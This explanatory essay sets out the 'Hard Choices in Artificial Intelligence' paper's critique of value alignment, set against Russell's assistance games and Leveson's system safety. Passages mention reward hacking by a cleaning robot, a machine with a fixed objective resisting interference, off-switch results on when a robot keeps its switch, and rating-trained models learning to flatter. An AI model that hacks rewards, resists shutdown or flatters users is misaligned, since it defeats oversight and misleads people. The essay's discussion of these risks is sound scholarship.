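# "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence" and the System-Safety Approach to AI

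## Background: the paper and the technical view of AI safety that it opposes

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a journal article by Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz, argues that mathematics alone cannot settle what it means to call an AI system safe. According to the paper, many of the settings where organisations now use AI have no agreed standard of safety for a machine to learn, and the people whom the system affects have to work one out by deliberation. Dobbe later added an argument from system safety, the branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson developed from the study of accidents in software-controlled systems. On this view, safety belongs to a whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines, so nobody can establish it by examining a model alone. Both arguments oppose a research programme that treats safety mainly as a technical problem,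 to be solved by building machines that learn what humans want.

All three authors took doctorates at the University of California, Berkeley, and two of them come from the mathematical side of engineering. Dobbe studied control engineering at Delft before his Berkeley PhD, then worked at the AI Now Institute in New York, and now teaches at TU Delft. Mintz is an operations researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whose profile of Mintz lists work on machine learning for personalised weight-loss programmes. Gilbert finished a PhD in "Machine Ethics and Epistemology" in 2021, as reported by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2021). CHAI employed him as a machine ethics researcher and helped to fund him while he worked on the article. Its founder, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, is the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the best-known advocate of the view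 that the article criticises.

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz posted a preprint of "Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence: Addressing Normative Uncertainty through Sociotechnical Commitments" in November 2019 and presented it as a poster that year at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. A one-page abstract followed at the 2020 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, and CHAI announced its acceptance on its website. Dobbe and colleagues published the full article in 2021 in volume 300 of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

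The preprint centered on a dispute between Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union over Amazon's face-recognition service Rekognition. The article replaced this case with a general framework and removed "normative uncertainty" from the title. The article still uses that phrase for cases where a standard exists and a machine could in principle learn it, and adds "normative indeterminacy" for situations in which people have not yet agreed on any standard.

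A *sociotechnical system* is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules through which it has its effects. For example, the Rekognition software is part of a sociotechnical system that also includes the officer who reads its matches, the police department's rule on how confident a match must be, and the person in the photograph. A *specification* defines what an AI system is to do: its inputs, its model of the world, its possible actions and its objective.

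Engineers write specifications in mathematics and code, which always leave out some of what people care about. Dobbe and colleagues call this shortfall the *sociotechnical gap*, a term from Mark Ackerman's 2000 work on software for people who work together. Ackerman defined it as the gap between "what we know we must support socially" and what engineers can support technically. For example, people decide without much thought what to tell a boss and what to tell a friend, but a privacy menu offers them only four settings. Dobbe and colleagues argue that this gap leads to the harms of deployed AI, including financial losses from automated welfare systems and discrimination by systems that process biometric data.

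### Russell's case for a machine that is unsure of its objective

Russell also starts from bad specifications. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine finds the actions that it can expect to achieve it. This works in closed worlds such as chess, but elsewhere people hardly ever manage to write down everything they want, and a machine that optimises an incomplete objective can do great damage to whatever they left out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely. Russell gives a more serious example in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where social media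 algorithms that maximise clicks learn to change their users, because more predictable users are easier to serve with something they will click on. More capability makes the problem worse, since a capable machine with a fixed objective also has reason to resist interference.

Russell's remedy, which he sets out in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), consists of three principles:

1. The machine has a single objective, to realise human preferences as far as it can.
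2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its information about them comes, ultimately, from human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" broadly, to mean a person's ranking of entire possible futures. He uses "behaviour" almost as broadly, counting commands, requests, inaction and even social structures as evidence of those preferences.

The second principle carries most of the weight, and it is not obvious that it should carry any. A machine that is uncertain about its reward function, but can never learn more about it, may as well ignore the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, state the standard result: such a machine behaves exactly as it would if its designers replaced all the candidate reward functions with their average. If the candidates are $R_1, \dots, R_n$ and the machine gives them probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$,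 it chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected reward,

$$p_1R_1(a) + p_2R_2(a) + \dots + p_nR_n(a).$$

A set-up from the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning paper illustrates this rule, though the two candidate preferences and the arithmetic are simplifications made here. A robot can make someone 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of one kind. The person values either only paperclips or only staples, at one point each, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. Making 50 of each scores 50 in either case, while making 90 of one kind scores 90 or 0, which averages 45. The robot therefore makes 50 of each, and half of them are useless to the person.

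Now let the robot ask first. Whatever the answer, it can make 90 of the right thing, so asking is worth 90 minus the cost of the question. That is 40 points better than hedging if the question is free. The advantage shrinks as the robot grows surer of the answer:

| Robot's probability that only paperclips count | Best action without asking | Expected score without asking | Score after asking | Gain from asking |
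| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 90 paperclips | 63 | 90 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 90 paperclips | 81 | 90 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 90 paperclips | 90 | 90 | 0 |

The last row is the standard model, in which the robot has no reason to ask anyone anything. Russell argues that averaging over objectives is harmless only when no further evidence can arrive, and a machine that works among people can nearly always get more evidence.

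People can also supply the evidence on purpose. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and infers the reward function that would make those actions optimal. In the cooperative version, the person and the robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function and so has a reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. When an expert went straight to the most rewarding spot, the robot learned little except where that spot was. It estimated the whole reward function better after a demonstration designed to teach, which visited both rewarding areas. Russell now calls such problems *assistance games*.

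The same reasoning gives a safety result when the robot must decide whether to go ahead with an action. In the off-switch game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to press the off switch. If $U$ is the action's value to the human and switching off has value 0, acting at once has expected value $\mathbb{E}[U]$. If the human blocks the plan exactly when it would do harm, waiting has expected value $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, which is never lower than $\mathbb{E}[U]$ or 0. For example, if the plan is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40, acting at once is worth 10 on average and waiting is worth 30, because the human stops the plan when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. The robot therefore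 leaves the switch alone without a separate rule of obedience, because the human's decision, unlike a power cut, is evidence about whether the plan is good.

This elegant result rests on demanding assumptions, including that the human never makes a mistake. To show what happens otherwise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler does not. Whether a robot should defer then depends on how its own uncertainty compares with the human's tendency to err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) later proved that if the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

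Russell lists other open problems, including how a machine should decide when its actions affect several people who want different things. Preferences also change, which raises the question of whether a machine should serve a person's preferences in 2022 or the same person's preferences in 2035. The machine might even change the later preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell also writes that AI needs "a theory of sociotechnical embedding", something like what city planning is for architecture, and that a system's real-world consequences are the measure of its success. Both sides of the dispute therefore consider AI's effects on society.

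Russell treats conflicting and changing preferences as research problems on the way to a machine that can learn what people want. Dobbe and colleagues object to the starting assumptions of value alignment, the project of building such machines. They think it is unwarranted to assume that a description of human values exists, or that a machine could discover one.

### Problems precise enough to test

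Russell's framework is a general theory of what machines should be, but much of the practical work on AI safety has been more piecemeal. An influential statement of that piecemeal approach, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, also appeared in 2016. They wanted to turn a vague worry about accidents into a list of problems that machine-learning researchers could start on immediately. They define an accident as a case where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results" (quoted in Raji and Dobbe, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, 2024). They sort accidents by where in the technical design process things went wrong.

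Most of their examples involve a fictional cleaning robot. It may knock over a vase because its objective covers only dirt (a negative side effect), or cover a mess so that its camera no longer detects it (reward hacking). It may face too many small decisions for humans to check them all (the problem of scalable oversight). While learning, it may try a wet mop on an electrical socket. Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

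The case for working this way is good and needs no theory of human values. A researcher can put the vase in a small simulated room, count how often the robot breaks it, change the training method and count again. Another laboratory can repeat the test and find any mistake. No comparable test exists for whether a cleaning robot is good for the people in the building. Critics of technical work also need to answer the objection that if engineers cannot make a robot avoid vases, no decision about vases, however democratic, will affect what the robot does. On this view, technical control comes first because every other kind of safety depends on it.

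Alignment practice has changed since 2021. Dobbe and colleagues criticised the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour, but developers of large language models came to rely instead on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to earn high predicted scores. (Dobbe co-authored *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), an article on the method's sociotechnical limits.) Developers also write down what they want. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude on a constitution, a document on how Claude should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Kutasov and colleagues, is a current example of such work. None of this gives a model the explicit uncertainty about human preferences on which Russell's theorems depend. Outsiders can read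 a constitution and object to a particular sentence, which they can't do with an inferred reward function, although the company that trains the model still decides how to respond.

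## The argument of Hard Choices: some standards of safety must be decided, not learned

Dobbe and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between normative uncertainty and normative indeterminacy. If a robot lacks information about whether its owner needs paperclips or staples, that is uncertainty, and asking the owner one question resolves it. Indeterminacy arises when people have not yet agreed on any standard, so there is none for the machine to learn.

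Suppose a police force wants software that identifies suspects from photographs. How many innocent people may it wrongly match for each suspect it finds? A company could ask every resident and record each answer perfectly, but the answers would conflict, and the company would still need a rule for combining them into one number. The residents may disagree about that rule too. Their answers may also change once the software is in use, because people who have never lived with cameras that can identify them have had little reason to form a view.

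The distinction is good but hard to apply. Dobbe and colleagues give no test for telling the two conditions apart, and scattered answers look much the same in both, so a developer can't easily know whether more data would make the answers agree. A single case can also involve both conditions. Discrimination law already settles part of what police may do with such software, though other questions may remain open.

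### Three accounts of vagueness

Dobbe and colleagues trace indeterminacy to vagueness, which philosophers often illustrate with a heap of sand. If someone removes one grain at a time, the heap eventually disappears, yet no single grain seems to make the difference. The article matches three philosophical accounts of this puzzle to three camps in the AI debate and the kind of feedback each prefers.

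According to *epistemicism*, a heap stops being a heap at an exact number of grains, even if nobody knows the number. Dobbe and colleagues see the same attitude in value alignment. If every pair of options has a correct ranking, it makes sense to collect evidence about that ranking, and the natural form of feedback is preference learning, in which a machine infers a reward function from people's choices. Dobbe and colleagues object that there is sometimes too little behaviour to learn from, and that observing it closely enough sometimes amounts to surveillance.

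*Ontic incomparabilism* holds that even someone who knew everything about the universe could not say where the heap ends, because the world contains no such boundary. Applied to values, it means that no single scheme could capture what all people care about. Dobbe and colleagues group many critics of automated classification under this view, including Luke Stark, who has compared facial recognition to plutonium. These critics favour refusal, the outright rejection of a system. The article leaves open whether refusal alone can lead to a fairer society, since refusal gives no guidance on what to build instead.

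On the third account, *semantic indeterminism*, a heap is whatever a community of speakers agrees to call one. Persians and Romans could draw the line in different places without either being wrong. The article's example is research on algorithmic fairness, which has produced many mathematical definitions of bias and many tools for making outcomes fairer between groups. But the tools leave designers or the public to choose among the definitions.

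This is a useful list of what each kind of feedback misses, but it is imprecise as a philosophical diagnosis. Mark Zuckerberg once said he would bet that a mathematical law governs whom and what people care about. Dobbe and colleagues used the remark to illustrate semantic indeterminacy in their 2019 preprint and epistemicism in the 2021 article. An engineer can also train a model on people's choices without any opinion on whether vague words like "heap" have exact boundaries.

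### Parity, and why a single score cannot represent it

The article's own position comes from Ruth Chang, a philosopher who holds the chair of jurisprudence at Oxford. Chang argues that two options can be *on a par*: a person can compare them, neither is better, and they are not equal either. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, retells the main argument for this, which uses two desserts:

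1. Someone who has tasted both finds apple pie neither better nor worse than lemon sorbet.
2. The same person finds pie with whipped cream better than plain pie.
3. Pie with whipped cream is still not better than the sorbet.
4. If plain pie and sorbet were equally good, the cream would have tipped the balance. It did not, so they are not equally good.

The third step is the most open to doubt, because one dessert might be slightly better without the eater noticing. Chang chose taste to make this objection harder to defend, since all that matters in the example is how the desserts taste to someone who has just tried them. Some philosophers still hold that hard choices are always a matter of ignorance, though *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes this view as a minority one.

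If Chang is right, no scoring system can represent the eater's judgement, because with any two scores, either one is higher or they are equal. Goodman points out that machine learning depends on such scores, since training needs an objective function that reduces success to a single value. Relying on scores also leads to bad inferences. If Alice picks pie over sorbet, a standard model concludes that she likes pie at least as much, and predicts that she will pick pie with cream over sorbet in future. If the desserts are on a par, neither conclusion follows.

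Goodman infers that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. In the main example, Goodman considers some competing definitions of fairness to be on a par. Only people can commit to one of them, and a machine can then apply it. This follows Chang's account, in which a person resolves a hard choice by putting their will behind one option, which gives them a new reason for it. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang adds that tossing a coin is always permissible when options are merely uncertain or incomparable, but never when they are on a par, at least as far as the options themselves are concerned. A machine should therefore recognise hard choices and ask a human.

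Could a machine recognise one? Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, thinks that today's AI agents cannot, because they are built to optimise, but sketches a design that might. The machine would hold several reward functions, each with a slightly different but defensible set of weights, and would count a choice as settled only if all of them agreed. Wang's example is a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, or Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose, with numbers invented here, that Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 4 for architecture, that Barcelona scores 4 and 8, and that a small discount raises Lisbon's cost score to 8.5:

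| Weight on cost | Weight on architecture | Lisbon | Barcelona | Lisbon with discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Average of the two | | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.25 |

Averaging over candidate objectives, as Russell's machine does when it can learn nothing more, produces a tie that the discount breaks. If a machine instead requires agreement, the first two rows conflict even with the discount, as in the example of the pie and the sorbet. Goodman's limit therefore applies to a single score, and a set of scores can avoid part of it. But someone has to decide which weights are defensible. The choice would be easy, for example, if 0.6 were the only permissible weight on cost.

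Wang also doubts that asking a human is always the answer. A self-driving car that handed over control at every hard choice would be useless and probably dangerous.

### The four practices and the Rekognition dispute

The preprint describes a case in which such choices arose. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) built a database of public arrest photos and used Amazon's Rekognition to compare it with photos of members of Congress. The software wrongly matched 28 of them, and about 40% of the false matches were people of colour, a disproportionate share. The ACLU concluded that the police should not use it. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set too low a confidence threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. The ACLU had used the default of 80%, while Amazon recommended 99% where accurate identification matters, as in police work.

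Part of this dispute is ordinary uncertainty that testing could resolve. Anyone with the photographs can repeat the test at a 99% threshold and count the errors, though the preprint notes that the ACLU did not explain in detail how it had assembled its data, which makes this harder. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. No test can establish how many missed matches are acceptable to avoid one false match, or who should set the threshold.

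The 2021 article divides AI development into four practices, each with its own dilemma. Developers may have to return to any practice as problems come up.

*Sociotechnical specification* means deciding whom a system serves, what it is for and how people will hold it to account. The dilemma is between inclusion and resolution, because involving more people makes the result more legitimate but harder to reach. According to the preprint, Amazon agreed on Rekognition's parameters with the private customers who meant to use it, without the people whose faces the police might search for. Amazon could therefore say that the product worked as intended, while the ACLU could say that it was unsafe for the public.

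In *featurization*, developers choose what the model can represent. Leaving something out may prevent the people affected from ever arguing about it, while including the wrong thing makes a contested category a fixed part of the code. The *Hard Choices* preprint asks whether Amazon should have built limits on use into Rekognition or let the algorithm extract any signal that improved its accuracy. It also mentions a 2017 study by Wang and Kosinski, who claimed to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Even if such a signal is real, the developers of a face-recognition system could decide that their model must not use it, but they would need a reason other than accuracy.

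*Optimization* covers training and testing, where the dilemma is between verification and validation. The article's wording is confusing because it swaps the usual definitions. Engineers usually follow Barry Boehm, for whom verification means checking whether a team is building the product right, and validation means checking whether it is building the right product. Dobbe and colleagues' longer descriptions make the contrast clearer. A team with limited time has to divide it between checking a system against its specification and finding out how it behaves among real people. Amazon had tested Rekognition extensively for common commercial tasks, but the ACLU tried it on something else. Amazon provided a threshold slider with advice for different uses, but a police officer could still leave it at 80%.

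The last practice, *integration*, concerns the system in use. Its dilemma is between exit and voice, terms that Dobbe and colleagues borrow from the economist Albert Hirschman. People who dislike a service can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice), and Dobbe and colleagues want both routes to stay open. Exit is hard to provide here. In the preprint, they suggest a channel through which vulnerable groups could opt out of a publicly operated system, but the software would presumably have to recognise people's faces to exclude them. That makes voice more important, and it requires someone who is obliged to listen.

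### Dissent and the option of not building

Dobbe and colleagues turn to the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson for a theory of voice. She treats democracy partly as a way of finding things out. In her view, a law is something like an experiment, and lawmakers learn from dissent that it is failing in ways they had not foreseen. The article defines dissent in AI development as deliberate feedback that differs from the system's earlier inputs and challenges the agreement behind its specification. The preprint mentions residents of Phoenix who complained that the self-driving car company Waymo had never asked if they wanted to take part in its tests. Waymo regularly published safety reports, but a better safety record does not address that complaint.

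"Hard Choices" says that developers should keep open the option of not designing the system if dissent persists and no consensus emerges. Several American cities, including San Francisco, had already made this kind of decision by banning their own agencies from using facial recognition.

This criticism of value alignment is only partly fair. Russell does assume, as Dobbe and colleagues object, that people have preferences for a machine to learn. But his idea of behaviour is broad enough that a protest also counts as evidence of those preferences. The preprint itself cites work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who accept that designers cannot avoid misspecifying reward functions and that outside institutions have to help.

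The remaining disagreement is about authority. Russell's machine treats a protest as information about what people want and acts on its revised estimate. Dobbe and colleagues would let a protest oblige the developers to change the specification or abandon the project, whatever the machine estimates. Even a human who can switch the machine off has less power than this, because the machine defers only while it expects the human's judgement to be better than its own.

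### From one chooser to many

Chang developed parity for a single chooser. Dobbe and colleagues say they are extending it to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, but the extension changes the idea more than they acknowledge. In the Rekognition dispute, neither side found the options on a par; each ranked them, and the rankings conflicted. The ACLU thought police use of the software was clearly wrong, while Amazon thought it was acceptable at the right setting. Conversely, Wang observes that a group of experts could agree on every relevant value, with complete certainty, and still find a choice hard.

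Individual and group choices also end differently. A person who chooses philosophy over law can become someone for whom philosophy was the right choice. If a city votes 60 to 40 for face recognition, the 40% still have the objection they started with. So Chang's account of how commitment resolves a hard choice does not apply to groups, at least not without a further argument, which the article doesn't give.

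The main conclusion of "Hard Choices" requires only a weaker claim than parity. If there is no ranking that everyone affected is obliged to accept, a machine cannot find one by learning. Lasting disagreement among reasonable people directly supports the claim that no such ranking exists.

The framework is weaker on how deliberation should end. Dobbe and colleagues say that developers must resolve in advance any indeterminacy that would prevent the system's successful operation, and should leave the rest for the people affected to interpret. But the ACLU and Amazon disagreed about whether Rekognition was operating successfully when it wrongly matched 28 politicians. The article has no voting rule, no deadline, and no way of deciding whose dissent is weighty enough to stop a project. Choosing not to build the system isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever benefits from the present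 arrangement, and crime victims may have an interest in the software too. Dobbe and colleagues fairly call the framework conceptual and preliminary, but a developer who followed it faithfully would still not know whose view should prevail.

Technical work can reduce the number of options people must deliberate over. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing organs over a wider area helps the sickest patients and reduces regional inequality, but it adds transport time and medical risk. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies and identified those that could be ruled out without debate, because another policy beat them on some measures and matched them on the rest. They left the choice among the remaining policies to transplant policymakers.

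### Human feedback and Reward Reports

Training chatbots with human feedback raises the same problem. Wang notes that a person who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily between two options on a par, or may have talked themselves into a preference while deciding. The training data record the same choice in all three cases.

*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) examines the three criteria that developers have commonly used to judge a model's answers. It quotes an influential 2022 Anthropic paper whose researchers mostly let paid workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Such workers have reason to guess what their mostly American, or at least Western, employers would like to hear. Their judgements are also made at one point in time, while values keep changing. And people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees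 with them to one that is correct, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to flatter.

These are good reasons not to treat the ratings as a record of human values. The proposed remedy is less clear. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues complain that companies both leave the criteria vague and impose their own values on everyone else. A company that defined "harmless" precisely would address the first complaint but aggravate the second. They propose designing institutions and decision processes together with the technology, so that somebody other than the company has a say in the definition, but they do not explain how those institutions would settle on one. They also assert that language models cannot reason, which has become harder to defend, but the question of whose judgement trains the model does not depend on that.

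Gilbert has tried to turn the ideas of *Hard Choices* (2021) into a form developers can use. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues addressed policy for reinforcement learning systems, and thanked Dobbe and Hadfield-Menell for comments. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out the proposed reports for engineers. In a Reward Report, developers state what a system optimises and why, and they keep updating the document after release as they learn how the system behaves. One worked example covers Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

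For Rekognition, such a report could record the default threshold, the reasons for it, the complaints about it and every later change. The ACLU and Amazon would then at least have had a shared document to argue about. But the developer writes the report, and learning who chose the threshold gives residents no power to change it.

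## The system-safety argument: a model cannot be safe on its own

Suppose the residents of a city gained a say over face recognition and agreed that the police may act only on matches with a confidence score of at least 99%. Someone would still have to make sure that every officer's software used this setting, notice when it didn't, and have the authority to step in. Deliberation can't enforce the limit it sets, so in 2021 Dobbe and colleagues turned to the work of Nancy Leveson at MIT. They quote a 2012 paper in which Leveson and Moses trace accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of safety-related constraints". "Hard Choices" discusses this idea in only a few lines, but much of Dobbe's later work applies it to AI in detail.

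### Safety as a control problem

Engineers traditionally explain an accident as a chain of failures in which, for example, a valve sticks, an alarm fails to sound, and an operator makes a mistake. They try to prevent accidents by strengthening the parts and putting barriers between one failure and the next. Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), argues that this explanation does not account for a growing number of accidents, because parts that all work as intended can still interact in ways that cause an accident.

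Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths. They then look for *hazards*, the system states that lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are bad enough, and derive *safety constraints* that keep the system out of those states. In a chemical plant, one constraint might be that the pressure in a reactor never exceeds a certain value. A *control structure* enforces the constraints. This hierarchy runs from automatic valves through operators and managers to government inspectors, and each level needs feedback from the one below. Safety is an *emergent* property of the system, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact.

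Leveson's main example is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Workers were restarting the plant after replacing the catalyst pellets in a reactor. As they warmed the reactor with a chemical called ethylbenzene, it reacted with the pellets and produced gas. An automatic system then closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. The gas could no longer escape, and the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could handle. The protective devices all worked as designed. Earlier tests had shown that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition later changed and nobody repeated the tests. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right written procedures.

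Leveson's method of hazard analysis, STPA, begins by asking stakeholders which losses matter. This is easy at a chemical plant, where everyone wants to avoid an explosion. With Rekognition, a wrongful match and a missed suspect are both losses, and engineers can't derive a constraint until somebody has decided how to weigh them. "Hard Choices" addresses how to make that decision. System safety then adds a way to specify who must enforce the decision and what they need to know to do so, which the 2021 framework lacked.

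Dobbe and colleagues' proposal doesn't fit perfectly with Leveson's approach. They want people who object to be able to reopen a specification at any stage, whereas she warns that changing requirements late in development is extremely expensive and can make a project fail. She recommends considering safety from the beginning, but people often discover what they object to only after living with a system.

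### Seven lessons for AI

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, takes seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* and draws advice for AI from each:

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's advice for AI |
| --- | --- |
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Look for hazards in the whole system |
| A chain of events cannot adequately describe an accident | Identify the constraints that people, rules and machines must enforce |
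| There may be better ways than probabilities to understand risk | Describe what the controller must achieve, do, observe and know |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Change that environment, and keep designers' and operators' understanding of the system in line |
| Highly reliable software is not necessarily safe | Include software and its suppliers in the hazard analysis |
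| Systems drift towards higher risk | Watch for drift through audits, investigations and incident reports |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Build a culture in which people can report problems without fear |

The first lesson is that reliability and safety are different, though easy to confuse. A component is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires, while safety concerns what happens to people. The policy brief *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives an example of each without the other. An accurate face-recognition system can be very dangerous when a malicious user wants to persecute a group, because it reliably finds the group's members. An AI weather forecast for aviation can be wrong without endangering anyone, because crews get real-time measurements and train for sudden changes in the weather.

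A reliable component can cause harm without anyone intending it. In the 2022 chapter, Dobbe describes a crime-prediction model that engineers have adjusted to meet a statistical definition of fairness. If the police already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily, officers will still make more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next model.

The weather example supports a narrower lesson than the one drawn from it. Aviation tolerates bad forecasts because its instruments and pilots are reliable, so safety still depends on reliable parts. But the example does show that testing the forecasting model alone is not enough to determine whether flying is safe.

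Probabilities raise a related problem. Developers usually train a model to do well on average, and a good average can include rare disasters. If a system makes a dangerous error with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent decisions, the chance of at least one such error is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in 10,000, to take an invented figure, the chance over 10,000 decisions is about 63%. Adding safeguards helps less than simple multiplication suggests. If two safeguards each fail once in 100 cases, both fail once in 10,000 cases only if their failures are independent. The general formula is

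$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A),$$

and if one mistaken assumption defeats both safeguards, $P(B \mid A)$ is close to 1 and the second adds almost nothing. At Moerdijk, the designers and the operators shared the belief that a runaway reaction was impossible, so the operators were poorly placed to catch the designers' mistake.

Leveson therefore judges risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints. Dobbe illustrates such constraints with a 2016 crash in Florida that killed the driver of a Tesla when the car, on Autopilot, drove into a crossing truck. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's automation could not identify the truck and had not been designed to. A constraint that addresses this failure is more useful to an engineer than a low average crash rate. It could require the car to detect crossing trucks, or it could prevent drivers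 from using Autopilot wherever a missed truck could kill someone.

Dropping probability estimates altogether would be a mistake, because controls can fail too, and choosing between two of them requires some estimate of how often each does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI companies' safety frameworks, which typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, with risk management in aviation and nuclear power. Aviation is one of the industries Dobbe holds up as a model. The defensible part of the third lesson is that a low estimated probability does not justify leaving out a fail-safe.

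Leveson uses the term *curse of flexibility* for a problem specific to software. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can make, but programmers can keep adding functions until nobody understands the result. Leveson wrote in 2012 that nearly all serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, which the programmers had implemented correctly.

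*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses a healthcare model with this kind of flaw. Its developers wanted to direct extra care to the sickest patients and used past healthcare costs as a measure of sickness. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias, but more accurate predictions of cost would not have removed it.

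Dobbe calls generative AI the epitome of the curse. Its developers cannot fully explain how a large model works, and they sell it to other companies that build products on it. This puts the programmers further from the people who know what a hospital or a school needs. When something goes wrong, commercial pressure favours adding another layer of software rather than redesigning the system. These are good reasons to expect trouble with requirements, but they don't show that a specialised model is always safer. The healthcare model had one narrow task and was still given the wrong goal.

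### What a controller needs, and the Dutch benefits scandal

Leveson uses the term *process model* for a controller's picture of whatever it controls. Dobbe uses it more broadly, for a description of the controller and its surroundings that covers four conditions:

1. **Goal:** the controller has objectives and safety constraints to enforce.
2. **Action:** it can affect the state of the system.
3. **Observability:** it can find out what state the system is in.
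4. **Model:** it has an adequate picture of how the system behaves.

Moerdijk had problems with several of these. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots, and the operators' understanding of the process did not include the reaction taking place. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat.

Leveson distinguishes four errors a controller may make when its picture of the system does not match reality: taking an unsafe action, failing to take a necessary one, acting at the wrong time, or stopping an action too soon or continuing it too long. Adding heat to an overheating reactor was an unsafe action. The plant's automatic control system failed to take a necessary action, because its designers had not set it up to halt the process when temperature and pressure became dangerous.

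Dobbe applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. According to the 2022 chapter, the tax authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Families fell deep into debt and lost their homes, and Dobbe also reports forced divorces and suicides. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority had used a risk classification model. Dobbe writes that algorithms in the case discriminated by ethnicity and income.

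The action condition held, since the model influenced decisions that severely affected households. The other three conditions did not. Officials relied on information they had no legitimate reason to use, nothing in the process represented how a false accusation would harm a family's finances and health, and no constraint protected families from unjustified accusations. A false accusation was an unsafe control action, and another control action was missing because families had no proper way to contest the accusation.

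Dobbe says AI played a central role in causing the harm, but the analysis gives at least as much reason to blame the institution around the model. Better predictions would have reduced the number of false accusations, but each remaining one would have been just as ruinous. Even with a bad model, a right to a fair hearing before any demand for money could have protected families.

The same passage of the chapter discusses SyRI (System Risk Indication), a separate government instrument that produced risk profiles to detect fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI and the legislation behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. According to the court, the legislation contained no information about which objective facts could justify concluding that someone posed an increased risk. The ruling shows a court acting as part of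 a control structure by enforcing a constraint that the government had failed to enforce on itself, although it did not address what caused the benefits scandal.

A human supervisor is often the last safeguard in such a structure. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the test driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against complacency. People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, so Uber could have foreseen the lapse. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues describe the driver as a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure of the larger system. The driver still bears some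 blame, but replacing the driver would have left the same arrangement in place.

### The dispute over the International AI Safety Report

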